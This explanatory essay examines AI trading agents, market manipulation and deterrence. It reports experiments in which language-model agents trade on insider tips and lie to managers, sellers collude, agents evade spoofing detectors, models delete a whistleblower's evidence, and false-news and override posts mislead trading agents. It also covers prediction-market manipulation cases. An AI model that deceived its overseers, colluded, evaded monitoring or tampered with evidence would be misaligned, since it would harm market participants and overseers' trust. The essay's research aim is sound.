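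Similar profits can come from a threat of punishment, a habit or a failure to explore, and a regulator who looks only at profits could not tell which. A newcomer can break up an unenforced arrangement by trading more, but if the arrangement is enforced, the other traders can punish the newcomer until it cuts back.

### Why coordination is a different legal problem

A trader acting alone can commit manipulation, but a cartel case normally requires some communication between the parties. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and concerted practices. Goldstein points out that investigators detect human collusion through explicit communication or shared intent, and these programs had neither.

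Two agents that have learned to buy less than they could may therefore fall outside both bodies of law. Their operators had no agreement, and all the agents' orders were real, so none gave a false signal about supply or demand.

Bubbles fit manipulation law more easily, because the speculators' trades push the price away from the asset's value and draw other people in. As with Nadia's spoofing agent, a European regulator would have an easier case than an American one, which would have to prove somebody's purpose.

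### Language models that state a rule and break it

Language models have usually been trained on text about market rules. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that knowledge affects what they do. Each model started with $100,000 and made three decisions a day for ten simulated days. The prompt set out the trading rules, and the software checked every order and rejected those that broke them.

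In one run based on Chinese share-trading rules, trades had to be within 10% of the previous day's close. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the share had "surged 15.4%", which was beyond the limit. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and stated that the order complied with all the rules.

In the main tests, the software rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3, averaged over sessions. Astra's figure is low partly because it submitted no orders in about 42% of its sessions, and each of those counted as zero. Among sessions with at least one order, the rates would be roughly 15% for Astra, 13% for Claude Fable and 23% for Kimi K3. Some rejections depended on details missing from the prompt, but supplying them made little difference for Astra and Claude Fable.

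The instructions mattered more. All three models had more orders rejected when prompted to maximize profit than when prompted to seek good returns within the rules. An aggressive persona raised Astra's rate from 3.2% to 14.6%. Luo and colleagues caution that the price paths differed between these groups, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

None of this was manipulation. Most of the rejected orders broke rules on price limits, resale or position size, and no order in the simulation could move a price, so a model had nothing to gain from spoofing. The experiment is better evidence against relying on a model's explanations of its orders. When Claude Fable reviewed recorded orders, it accepted more of the forbidden ones if it could read the trader's explanation, though it made this error less often when told to check the rules explicitly. An operator who reads only an agent's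 explanations could make the same mistake.

### How much depends on the simulation and the reward

Byrd's simulated fast traders kept responding to fake orders while losing hundreds of thousands of dollars a day, whereas a real firm would change its software or stop trading within days. Spoofers can adapt too. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), later work by Wang and Wellman found that spoofers could evade detectors as the detectors improved, but that their spoofing became less effective. The profits in these experiments are therefore a poor guide to what an agent could earn on a real exchange. The learning process is more likely to carry over, because real orders move prices and Coscia's victims responded to his.

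Mizuta found that an agent trained only on past prices cannot learn to manipulate the market. But a firm that wants to trade large orders cheaply needs its agent to learn how trades move prices, since that movement accounts for most of a large order's cost. The more realistic the simulator, the more profitable manipulation the agent can find. Developers therefore can't solve this problem by improving the simulator. They have to restrict the agent's actions or change its reward. Byrd's restricted agent did not spoof, but it also could not use any strategy that involves an order waiting to be filled.

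The reward an agent is trained on matters at least as much. A score based only on trading profit includes the gain (qG) and the cost of trading (C) from the manipulator's calculation, qG − pS − C, but leaves out the sanction (pS). A 20-year prison sentence has no effect on such an agent's training unless somebody adds a penalty to the score.

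## Does the threat of punishment change what an AI agent does?

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn gave GPT-4 a simulated job managing a company's investments, in which it received a tip about an unannounced merger. Trading on such a tip is insider trading, a crime in most countries with a share market. According to *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), GPT-4 made the trade under pressure from its managers and hid its reasons when it reported back. Strong prohibitions in its instructions reduced the deception but did not eliminate it. Scheurer and colleagues also varied the perceived risk of getting caught. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment matters mainly because later researchers have reused it.

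An AI model cannot go to prison and has no money of its own. A penalty can still affect what it does in three ways:

- The developer can subtract a penalty from the agent's score during training.
- Someone can warn the agent about the penalty in its instructions.
- Someone can impose a sanction after the agent breaks a rule.

### Penalties in the training score

A training penalty can work on an agent that knows nothing about the law. Suppose a round of spoofing earns $80, as in the earlier example, and the developer runs a spoofing detector during training. Each time the detector flags a round, the agent loses $1,000 from its score. If the detector flags a share d of the rounds, the average score for a round of spoofing is

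$80 − d × $1,000

which is negative once d exceeds 8%. The update rule then makes spoofing rarer. Byrd's learner responded in much this way when it got less reward for profits that looked like spoofing.

The agent has to be penalised often enough to learn from it. If the detector flagged only one in 301 rounds of spoofing, an agent could spoof 100 times and still have a 72% chance of never losing a point. A developer who can recognise every round of spoofing in the simulator can avoid this problem by subtracting fewer points every time the agent spoofs.

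It is harder to stop the agent from learning to evade the detector instead of giving up the manipulation. Suppose a subtler version of the trick earns only $60 a round, but the detector flags just 1% of rounds. The agent's average score after penalties is $50, so it learns that version. Byrd's penalised learner may have done something similar.

A realistic penalty may also be too weak. The scheme described earlier costs $5,000 and has an even chance of making $50,000. If the authorities punish 1 manipulation in 301, the scheme is still profitable on average, even with a $1 million sanction. A developer who simulated law enforcement accurately would therefore train the agent to manipulate the market. To prevent this, the developer has to punish manipulation in training more heavily or more reliably than the law does. The agent's restraint then depends on the developer's choices, and a tougher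 regulator has no effect on a finished agent unless someone retrains it or tells it about the change.

### Warnings about getting caught

A warning in the prompt requires no training, but it works only if the agent gives it more weight than whatever else the prompt asks for. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues tested this in October 2026 by rerunning the insider-trading scenario on seven downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and are weaker than the best current ones.

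In the scenario, public research recommends holding a share, while an insider tells the agent that a merger is imminent. The agent decides whether to trade and reports its reasons to a manager, who then asks directly whether it knew about the merger. In one condition, the prompt warned that regulators were watching closely and would probably detect the trade. In another, it said that detection was unlikely and that similar trades had gone unpunished. In a third, it threatened layoffs, the firm's closure and possibly the agent's deletion if performance did not improve.

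The researchers ran each condition 2,800 times with a single agent and 2,800 times with a team of three. In the teams, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third traded and reported to the manager.

| Condition | Single agents that traded on the tip | Teams that traded on the tip | Single agents that traded and hid the reason | Teams that traded and hid the reason |
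| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection likely | 22.1% | 61.5% | 89.3% of those that traded | 90.7% of those that traded |
| Detection unlikely | 45.4% | 67.5% | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Threat of closure and deletion | 41.5% | 95.6% | 90.4% | 90.9% |

Single agents traded about half as often when detection was likely, but teams traded nearly as often either way. The warning did not make the offenders more honest. The warning itself probably deterred less than this comparison suggests, because the prompt in the other condition reassured the agents and may have encouraged some of the trading.

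The operator's instructions had a larger effect than the likelihood of detection. Single agents traded, hid the reason and kept denying it under questioning in about 19% of runs when detection was likely and 38% when it was unlikely. Across all five conditions in the experiment, the rate was 7% when the prompt told the agent to act lawfully and 60% when it told the agent to pursue its objective even by deception.

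### When a fine becomes a price

The threat of a penalty can even make behaviour worse. In a 2000 study, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found that parents were late to collect their children from daycare more often after the centres introduced a fine. The parents apparently treated the fine as the price of being late.

Okamoto and colleagues looked for the same effect in twelve language models. Each model acted as a company's purchasing assistant and had to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation covered purchases over $1,000 and favoured suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The certified suppliers were also slower and delivered lower quality, so the assistant had no commercial reason to choose them.

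When the prompt said only that the regulation required a certified supplier, ten of the twelve models complied every time. The researchers then added to the prompt that an audit was "unlikely but possible" and that the fine was $2,400. If "unlikely" means a 20% chance, as they assumed, the expected fine is $480 and breaking the rule saves $1,920 on average. Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%. Gemini's compliance returned to 100% when an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, as Becker's model would predict.

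In Okamoto and colleagues' results, penalty information substantially reduced compliance in some models, although they write that it did so in all of them. Five models still complied every time after the prompt mentioned the small fine. Compliance in four others fell by 12 points or less, which could easily be chance with at most 25 trials per setting. The effect was more common when the prompt only stated that the regulation existed. With that wording, the same warning cut Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance from 60% to 8% and Kimi K2.5's from 93% to 40%.

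The warning told the models both the size of the fine and the low chance of an audit, so the experiment can't show which one had the harmful effect. Either way, it suggests that an operator who wants an honest trader should state the ban on manipulation and leave out the odds of punishment. That may not be enough if the agent has a search tool, since it could look up how rarely regulators prosecute.

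Some models complied far more often when the prompt included news that another company had paid a fine. Under the weak warning, this news raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. If this carries over to trading, regulators might deter some AI traders by publicising their cases, as long as the traders' operators give them access to that news.

But compliance nearly disappeared under an urgent deadline, and trading involves many real deadlines. With the softer wording and the small fine, no model complied more than 9% of the time once an employee said the purchase was urgent. Adding an order to follow all laws regardless of what users ask brought only Qwen 3.5 Flash back to 100%, while Grok reached 12% and DeepSeek V3.2 stayed at zero.

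*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer stronger evidence of deterrence, but it is weak evidence about what a model would do when managing an account for an operator. In the simulation, language models played the inhabitants of a country and decided whether to commit crimes. They offended much more when the prompt said that people rarely got into trouble. In three scenarios, they committed no crimes when the prompt said that serious consequences were likely. However, a model playing a person may simply reproduce the common belief that punishment deters people.

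### Sanctions after the act

A sanction can change an agent's later behaviour only by changing something that affects its choices, such as its memory, instructions, tools or the model itself. If a broker takes a fine from the operator's account and the agent never sees it, the agent will trade tomorrow as it did today. The same is true if the operator starts a fresh copy with no record of the fine. The sanction must also interfere with one of the agent's goals.

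Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, combined a warning with a sanction. Five sellers and five buyers, all language models, traded a metal for 30 rounds. Each unit was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. The sellers could message one another. In some sessions, the prompt included a warning that an overseer was reading these messages and that colluding sellers would lose their trading licences. If the overseer found serious collusion, the software limited every seller to five characters a message for the rest of the session.

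In other sessions, the sellers' chief executive told them in a message that management was scoring them on their average price and would decommission any seller that did not keep healthy margins.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | $90.52 | $451 |
| Overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Both | $96.16 | $450 |

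The overseer lowered prices when there was no pressure from the chief executive, but made almost no difference once that pressure had been applied. The sellers seem to have responded more to the number management was scoring than to profit, because the higher prices brought no clear increase in total profit. An operator who scores an AI trader on one narrow measure could get similar results.

The threat of losing a licence probably does not explain the lower prices. The sellers at first discussed prices openly, despite the warning, and coordinated less after the software restricted their messages. Some then tried to signal with single characters, such as a downward arrow. The restriction made collusion harder whether or not any seller feared further punishment. A high price is also imperfect evidence of collusion, since a seller under pressure might independently refuse to lower its price.

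In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) followed agents for longer after punishing them. In November 2026 they built a simulated town in which ten agents, all using the same Grok model, could work, talk, vote and commit crimes. An agent could punch, intimidate or rob another agent, or burn down a building. A successful crime earned the agent money or Influence, a measure of status that also raised its pay. Victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the software punished the offender immediately if it found the report proven.

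The researchers compared two kinds of proof over five pairs of runs, each lasting two simulated days. In one version, a report succeeded with roughly the probability that police in New South Wales take legal action over a similar crime. In the other, the software checked a signed record of every action, so a true report always succeeded.

| | Uncertain proof | Certain proof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports proven | 21 of 50 | 36 of 39 |
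| Total crimes | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by agents other than Anchor | 28 | 11 |
| Sanctions followed by another crime by the same agent | 18 of 21 | 31 of 36 |

One agent, called Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes. It received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept offending. The median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Seven of the eight sanctions that were not followed by another crime came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to offend again.

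Agents could still expect to gain Influence from crime, so their offending isn't clear evidence that deterrence failed. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of Influence and a proven report took away 210, but victims or witnesses reported about a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected loss would have been only about 69 points, so an agent that cared only about Influence would have kept offending too. To remove the expected gain from intimidation, others would have had to report more than 38% of it, or the sanction would have had to be larger.

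But Anchor probably was not making this calculation. Its profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as more conflict. The other nine agents faced the same payoffs and rarely offended. In an earlier set of runs, switching off the effects of Influence reduced crime in only three of six comparisons. The agents' profiles seem to have mattered much more than their incentives. An operator who tells an AI trader to be ruthless may likewise create an agent that does not treat a sanction as a loss.

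The other agents committed fewer crimes when every reported crime was proven, so the certainty of proof may have deterred them. But the prompt also told them that reported crimes were always proven, so the improvement may have come from that warning. The agents were generally slow to learn from consequences. For example, when the researchers made the town's operator dishonest, the agents it was cheating filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded.

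The experiment used one model and one very aggressive profile, and the researchers designed the record system they were testing. They planned the comparisons in advance and published every run. They also tested software that blocked the four criminal actions, and no crimes occurred in those eight runs, despite 124 attempts.

### Deterrence, trained refusal or awareness of a test?

An agent may behave well under threat for reasons other than the threat. Its training may have taught it to refuse to manipulate markets whatever the penalty, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. Researchers can try to separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

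| Explanation | If the risk of detection falls | If the situation looks less like a test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterrence | More violations | Little change |
| Trained refusal | Little change | Little change |
| Awareness of a test | Little change, unless the new prompt looks less like a test | More violations |

Different models fit different rows. Gemini 3 Flash's choice of supplier closely tracked the expected fine, which looks like deterrence. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash complied at least 90% of the time at every level of enforcement. That looks more like a trained habit of obeying rules, although both models complied less under an urgent deadline.

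An agent's stated reason for refusing may be little help in predicting whether it will keep refusing. In two further versions of the insider-trading test, the agent had already declined to use the tip. A single agent later traded anyway in 33.1% of runs when it had declined on legal and ethical grounds, and in 35.0% when it had declined mainly because it might get caught. An operator who sees a refusal on legal or ethical grounds in the log should not assume that the agent won't trade later.

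Awareness of a test is the hardest explanation to rule out. A warning that regulators are watching closely may make a prompt look artificial, so some of the apparent deterrence in the insider-trading test could be models behaving well because they suspect a test. Okamoto and colleagues put their requests in an ordinary workplace chat to reduce this problem, but they could not be sure what the models inferred. An agent that behaves well only because it suspects a test may behave worse with a real account.

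### Training agents to obey the law anyway

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that in high-stakes settings the law should instead require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders. These agents would be "loyal to their principals, but only within the bounds of the law". The paper calls an agent without this limit an "AI henchman". Under the proposal, the law would also place duties directly on AI agents. This would be a large change, because legal duties now apply only to people and the organisations they run.

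The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of what will happen if he breaks it. Deterrence is designed for that person. A law-following agent would treat the fact that something is illegal as a reason not to do it, so it would obey even if nobody was watching. Such an agent would be useful in a market where regulators catch few manipulators.

O'Keefe and colleagues focus mainly on AI agents in government, where officials often have immunity from lawsuits. They present the idea as a complement to liability. The argument also applies to markets, because AI traders can break the law without their operators intending it. The details remain unsettled. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that more than forty scholars discussed them in August 2025, but it does not try to state a consensus.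 In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) examined whether an AI agent could have legal duties without being a legal person, and drew an analogy to Spain's "entities without legal personality."

Training can change how agents behave. Onyame and colleagues trained their seven models on general examples of honesty, none of which involved insider trading. They then had a smaller, honesty-trained model guide each model's answers. The share of runs in which a single agent traded on the tip and lied about it to the end fell from 31% to 6%. For teams, it fell from 62% to 15%. These improvements were larger than those from the detection warning, though honesty is a much simpler aim than obeying securities law.

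The law is often vague. Intent to cancel, for example, is hard to define. A market-making agent expects to cancel most of its orders, so if it read America's spoofing ban too strictly, it would stop quoting prices. If it read the ban too loosely, it could excuse a program like Coscia's. The European rule doesn't depend on intent, but it requires the agent to predict whether others will misread its order.

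O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers no longer need to translate laws into code, because current models can read statutes, look up cases and consult a lawyer when unsure. But a fast trading agent can't consult a lawyer before each order. Understanding a rule also doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a price was beyond the legal limit and tried to trade at it anyway.

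Someone must also decide which laws the agent should follow. In *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier informal version of the proposal, O'Keefe asked only for compliance with a defined set of human rules, not every law. An agent that trades in several countries will face different rules. For manipulation, it can usually follow the strictest one, because a trader can almost always decline to place an order without breaking any law. This works less well for a market maker with a duty to keep quoting, or when one country's regulator demands records that another country's privacy law protects.

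The most serious difficulty is that operators can choose a different agent if one refuses. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models ten times each on a scenario in which a chief executive had apparently injured a whistleblower and wanted the evidence deleted. Seven models deleted it every time and four never did. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the victim in all ten runs, while GPT-4.1, an older model from the same company, complied in all ten. The models may have suspected a test, but an operator who wanted an obedient model would have had several to choose from.

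Operators who can download a model can also retrain it. The honesty training used fewer than 20,000 examples, and similar methods could presumably make a model less honest. Often a new prompt is enough. Even after the full honesty training, teams facing the threat of closure traded on the tip in 55% of runs when prompted to be ruthless, compared with 6% when prompted to act lawfully. A law-following agent can therefore protect a market from a careless operator, but an operator who wants to manipulate the market will replace the agent unless they have some other reason not to.

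## What changes when the trader can also act outside the market?

An operator who wants to manipulate a market may want an agent to do more than place orders, and many agents can also send messages, publish posts and use other computers. These abilities matter most in prediction markets, where a trader can win by changing an event or the record of it. As those markets grew in 2025 and 2026, several people apparently tried this, and others allegedly traded on secrets about events. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that AI agents were involved, but the cases show what such schemes require.

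### What people did as prediction markets grew

Polymarket used to settle its bets on the day's highest temperature in Paris with a single sensor near the edge of Charles de Gaulle Airport. According to Euronews (2026), the sensor's reading rose by 4°C in twelve minutes on 6 April 2026 and passed 22°C, while other sources showed different figures. One user had bet heavily on more than 21°C when the consensus was 18°C, and made almost €30,000. The reading jumped again, by 5°C, on the evening of 15 April, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a user bet $119 this time and made $21,398.

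The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that no other weather station in the area had recorded the second jump, and that the winning bet was 20 times the user's typical one. The user then deleted the account. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the French weather service filed a complaint about tampering with an automated data system. People online suggested that somebody had warmed the sensor with a hair dryer or a lighter, but nobody has confirmed either. Police were still investigating in late April, and by then Polymarket had switched to a sensor at another airport. Charles de Gaulle airport also relies on these readings to operate safely, so a false one could do much more harm than a lost bet.

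Schneier (2026) writes in *Hacking Polymarket* that other bettors threatened a journalist because his story was helping to verify an event. If a contract settles on a published report, a bettor who gets the report changed gains as much as one who changes the event.

In May 2025, videos on social media appeared to show a political candidate trading on his own candidacy on Kalshi, a US-regulated prediction market. Kalshi's compliance team contacted him the same day, according to the CFTC (2026), and later fined and suspended him.

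The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information* sets out the allegations in a New York criminal case against Gannon Van Dyke, an American special forces soldier. Van Dyke allegedly helped plan the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. According to the allegations, he opened a Polymarket account eight days before the raid and bet about $33,000 that American forces would enter Venezuela and that Maduro would lose power. He allegedly made about $410,000, sent most of it through a foreign cryptocurrency vault, and asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming that he had lost access to his email. He has pleaded not guilty.

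### Knowing an outcome and changing it

Prosecutors accuse Van Dyke of using secret information, but they do not claim that he changed the outcome to win his bets. The raid would presumably have gone ahead if he had never placed them. If someone did warm the Paris sensor, that person needed no secret information beyond their own plan to do it.

Trading on a secret takes money from the other side of the bet and may betray an employer or a government, but it usually moves the price towards the truth. Someone who changes an outcome makes an accurate forecast wrong. A trader who had correctly predicted 18°C in Paris would have lost to one who made the sensor show 22°C. Changing an outcome can also harm people who have never heard of the market, such as airline passengers.

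The same person may have private information about an event and be able to influence it. A candidate knows privately whether he plans to withdraw, and he can also withdraw because he has bet on it. Van Dyke took part in the operation he was betting on, so he might have had influence over its timing, though prosecutors have not alleged that he used it.

### The CFTC's advisory and what followed

On 25 February 2026 Kalshi announced that it had disciplined the candidate, as well as a YouTube channel's editor who had probably known what was in the channel's videos before betting on them. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, no regulated American exchange had previously disciplined a trader for alleged manipulation of an event contract. The CFTC's enforcement staff said in an advisory the same day that both traders might also have broken federal law.

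Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) explains that the CFTC staff advisory treated influence over an event and misuse of confidential information as separate problems. A trader may break the rules by trading on an event they can directly or indirectly influence, or by using confidential information in breach of a duty to keep it secret. According to King & Spalding's *New Trick, Same Crime?* (2026), the advisory also covered wash trading, disruptive trading and other manipulation, and reminded exchanges of their own duty to keep records and watch for misconduct.

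The advisory created no new offence. In both cases the staff pointed to Rule 180.1, the general ban on fraud, which covers only intentional or reckless conduct. That rule is easier to apply to the editor than to the candidate. The editor apparently misused the channel's secrets, whereas a candidate who bets on his own withdrawal may owe nobody a duty to keep his plans quiet. A regulator would have to argue instead that he deceived the people who traded with him.

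King & Spalding add that someone who obtains secret information by deception could break the rule even without owing a duty to an employer. This may matter for AI agents that can get into other people's computers.

Federal charges followed in April. Van Dyke's case was the CFTC's first for insider trading in event contracts, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). His lawyers argue that he was gambling, and that the contracts had no direct link to an economic outcome and so were not "swaps", the kind of financial contract the Commodity Exchange Act covers. At a hearing on 7 October, Judge Margaret Garnett asked them to consider Venezuela's oil wealth, according to Fisher's *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026). Garnett later refused to dismiss the charges but left for trial the question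 of whether the contracts were swaps, which could decide three of the five counts, according to Inquisitr's *Soldier Gannon Van Dyke goes on trial accused of winning $400,000* (2026).

The answer also matters for outcome manipulation, because if event contracts of this kind are not swaps, the CFTC's rules against manipulation may not cover them either. Prosecutors would then rely more on laws against what the trader did outside the market, such as making threats or tampering with equipment. The French complaint was already based on such a law.

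| Case | Alleged wrong | What the trader needed | Latest known position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris sensor | Changing a record | Access to the sensor | Police investigating in April 2026 |
| Threatened journalist | Trying to change a record | A way to send threats | No known result |
| Candidate on Kalshi | Betting with influence over the outcome | His own candidacy | Fine and suspension |
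| YouTube editor | Using a secret | A job on the channel | Discipline by Kalshi |
| Soldier | Using a secret | A role in the raid | Trial set for 7 December 2026 |
| Former Google engineer | Using company secrets | A job at Google | Lawyers considering defences in July 2026 |

The engineer allegedly made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. Only Kalshi's two cases have clearly ended, so a would-be manipulator in late 2026 has little basis for estimating how heavily courts will punish this conduct.

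### What an agent can do from a keyboard

Most of these people had something that an AI agent lacks, such as physical access to the sensor or a place on the ballot. But an agent could have sent the threats, and it could have obtained some of the secrets if its operator had connected it to a work email account. The insider trading tests described earlier suggest that some agents would then trade on what they found.

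An agent can also publish false information. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, October 2026) tested how easily such posts would mislead other AI traders. The researchers gave market data and news about 15 American shares to an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They then added an invented item to the news. The imagined attacker could only post in public and did not know the agent's model or instructions. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent changed what it traded or how much.

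False news succeeded 62% of the time over roughly 10,000 decisions, while messages that told the agent to ignore its instructions succeeded only 14% of the time. This makes sense because an agent that trades on news is already supposed to react to it. The effect depended heavily on whether a post looked credible. Some posts changed every decision but had no effect when they made the same claim without the superficial signs of credibility.

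Better models helped only partly. With GPT-4o, some kinds of attack stopped working, but attacks that used invented facts still succeeded 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better. Both models are now well behind the best available, so these figures may overstate the danger from current models.

A successful attack led the agent to commit about $16,000 of its $20,000 in buying power. If a thousand such agents read the same post and reacted alike, they would place $16 million of orders. Orders of that size would hardly move Apple's share price, but they could move a small company's a lot. An AI trader that had bought or shorted the shares beforehand would profit.

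However, Wang and Saxena measured decisions, not prices or profits. Their agent was also a very simple trend follower that had no way to check a story before trading on it. The experiment shows that a post can mislead this kind of agent, but to manipulate a market, an attacker would also need enough such agents following the same news.

False posts can move human traders too. In 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and American shares lost about $136 billion within three minutes. Those hackers needed a trusted account, but if trading agents also react to unknown accounts, a manipulator needs less skill.

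### Does a manipulator still need a partner?

Hanson argued that sabotage is rare mainly because few people have both the skill and the money for it, and looking for a partner risks exposure. Event contracts have already weakened this protection against human traders. The second Paris bet cost $119 and made a profit of about 180 times that, so whoever placed it had little need for an investor. Van Dyke made roughly twelve times his stake.

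An agent weakens it further by supplying skills that the operator lacks. An operator with $50,000 and no technical knowledge once had to confide in a programmer or a forger to get their help. A capable agent can write the program or the forged press release itself, and it already has access to the money in its trading account.

Using an agent may still expose the operator, because when the agent runs on a developer's computers, the developer can read what it is doing, much as an accomplice could. If a scheme needed 25 separate acts and the developer had a 2% chance of noticing each one, the risk of exposure would be about 40%, the same as with the 25 human saboteurs described earlier. If the operator instead downloads a model and runs it independently, the developer can't see what it is doing.

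Twenty-five people each have their own conscience and fears, but 25 copies of a model tend to behave alike when they get the same request. An operator who finds that one copy will help can therefore expect the others to help too.

An AI trader would still need human help with physical acts. For example, some prediction markets take bets on wildfires (Paddison, 2026, *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*). An agent cannot start a fire, and if it tried to pay someone to do so, that person could tell the police. This risk of exposure is still a strong protection against violence and physical sabotage, but it is much weaker where the outcome depends on a file, a web page or something a person might be persuaded to write.

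### The calculation when an agent does the work

The people behind an agent may have much less at stake than someone who carried out the same scheme personally.

The trader in the scheme described earlier could expect to lose $80,000 on average, because of a 10% chance of a $1 million sanction. Suppose that an agent carries out the same scheme for $50 of computing instead of $5,000, and that its operator, who never asked for it, faces only a $50,000 fine. Then

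0.5 × $50,000 − 0.1 × $50,000 − $50 = +$19,950

The agent's result is $99,950 better than the human's, with $95,000 of the difference coming from the smaller sanction and $4,950 from the cheaper attempt. If the operator faced the full $1 million sanction, the agent's scheme would lose $75,050 on average, almost as much as the human one. Cheap labour alone therefore does not make manipulation worthwhile when the gain is large and the penalty is severe.

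The fine would have to exceed $249,500 to remove the profit. American law allows more, with a civil maximum of about $1.5 million for manipulation, and a European regulator could also go much higher. But an operator who, like Nadia, had not known about the scheme might pay far less, or nothing.

Acting outside the market could also raise the chance of getting caught, because it leaves evidence in more places, such as message logs or a weather service's records. But with a $50,000 fine, the scheme would stay worthwhile until the operator's chance of paying the fine reached 49.9%, a higher risk than most financial crimes carry.

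### Two hundred small attempts

Most people who could change some minor outcome would gain too little to bother. Suppose an attempt brings in $250 on average, counting failures, and takes a person $300 worth of effort. Two hundred attempts would leave that person $10,000 worse off before any punishment. An agent that can make each attempt for $2 of computing would net $49,600.

It would also do so quite reliably. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, a person who tries once for $50,000 could easily end up with nothing, while 200 independent attempts at $500 each will bring in between about $43,000 and $57,000 in 95% of cases. Prediction markets can offer many such opportunities, because temperature contracts alone add a new question for each listed city every day.

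Someone who offends 200 times will probably get caught if each attempt carries a 1% chance of detection. The chance of escaping every time is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of getting caught at least once is about 87%.

Whether this deters anyone depends on how the exchange responds. Suppose the exchange notices only one odd $250 win, takes back the $250, adds a $1,000 fine and closes that account, while the agent continues from other accounts. The expected penalty is then $12.50 per attempt, and the whole scheme still makes about $47,100.

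Now suppose investigators can link the attempts, so the first detection exposes the scheme, stops it and leads to a $50,000 fine. The agent then makes only about 87 attempts on average before it is caught or finishes, and the operator loses about $21,800 on average.

| 200 attempts worth $250 each | Average result |
| --- | --- |
| A person, at $300 of effort each | −$10,000 |
| An agent, at $2 each, never caught | +$49,600 |
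| An agent, with each detected attempt punished separately | +$47,100 |
| An agent, with the first detection ending the scheme | −$21,800 |

Stopping the scheme early does more than the fine here. If the agent could finish all 200 attempts before anyone acted, the operator would still make about $6,300 after the expected fine. Investigators therefore have to connect the accounts while the scheme is still running. The Paris bets suggest that repetition helps investigators. One odd reading might have been a fault, but two in ten days, each accompanied by a winning bet, looked far more suspicious.

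These results are sensitive to the 1% detection rate. If the rate were 1 in 301, as Putniņš estimated for closing prices, the chance of getting caught at least once would fall to about 49%, and the scheme would make about $12,000 on average, even if a single detection ended it.

The calculation also assumes that an agent can find 200 chances to make $250 without supervision, which nobody has shown. The agent might lose money on hopeless ideas, but each failed attempt costs only $2. If each attempt has a 1% chance of making $500, it brings in $5 on average, which still exceeds its cost when nobody punishes it.

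### Logs, refusals, thin markets and rivals

Records did a lot to restrain people in the recent cases, or at least to identify them. JURIST's *US soldier pleads not guilty to using classified intel on Venezuela* reports that, according to Polymarket's chief executive, the company noticed Van Dyke's trading and passed it to the government. Prosecutors also plan to use cryptocurrency exchange records and the results of subpoenas and search warrants, according to PBS's *U.S. soldier pleads not guilty to using Maduro raid intel*. An AI agent that runs through a developer and a broker leaves additional records of its instructions and everything it did.

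These records deter an operator only if someone is likely to read them before the money is gone. Van Dyke allegedly withdrew most of his winnings on the day of the raid, and police arrested him in April. An operator who runs a downloaded model can also delete the model's logs, but not the exchange's.

Some models will refuse to help. In the test with the injured whistleblower, four of the 16 models never deleted the evidence. Refusals protect the market much better against one large scheme than against many small ones. If a model refused 90% of the time, it would still make 20 of the 200 attempts. Those would bring in $5,000, while all the computing would cost $400. But the developer would also have 180 refused requests from a single customer, which is a strong reason to investigate and close the account. A developer who records refusals and acts on them can therefore deter operators when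 refusals alone would not.

Thin liquidity, meaning that few people are offering to trade, limits how much anyone can win from a single contract. The $119 bet in Paris paid so well because somebody was willing to sell contracts at about half a cent each, and a bet of $100,000 would have pushed the price up long before it was filled. This limit does little to stop an agent that seeks only $250 at a time, and it is weakening as the markets grow. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather contracts had risen by 500% in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion annually.

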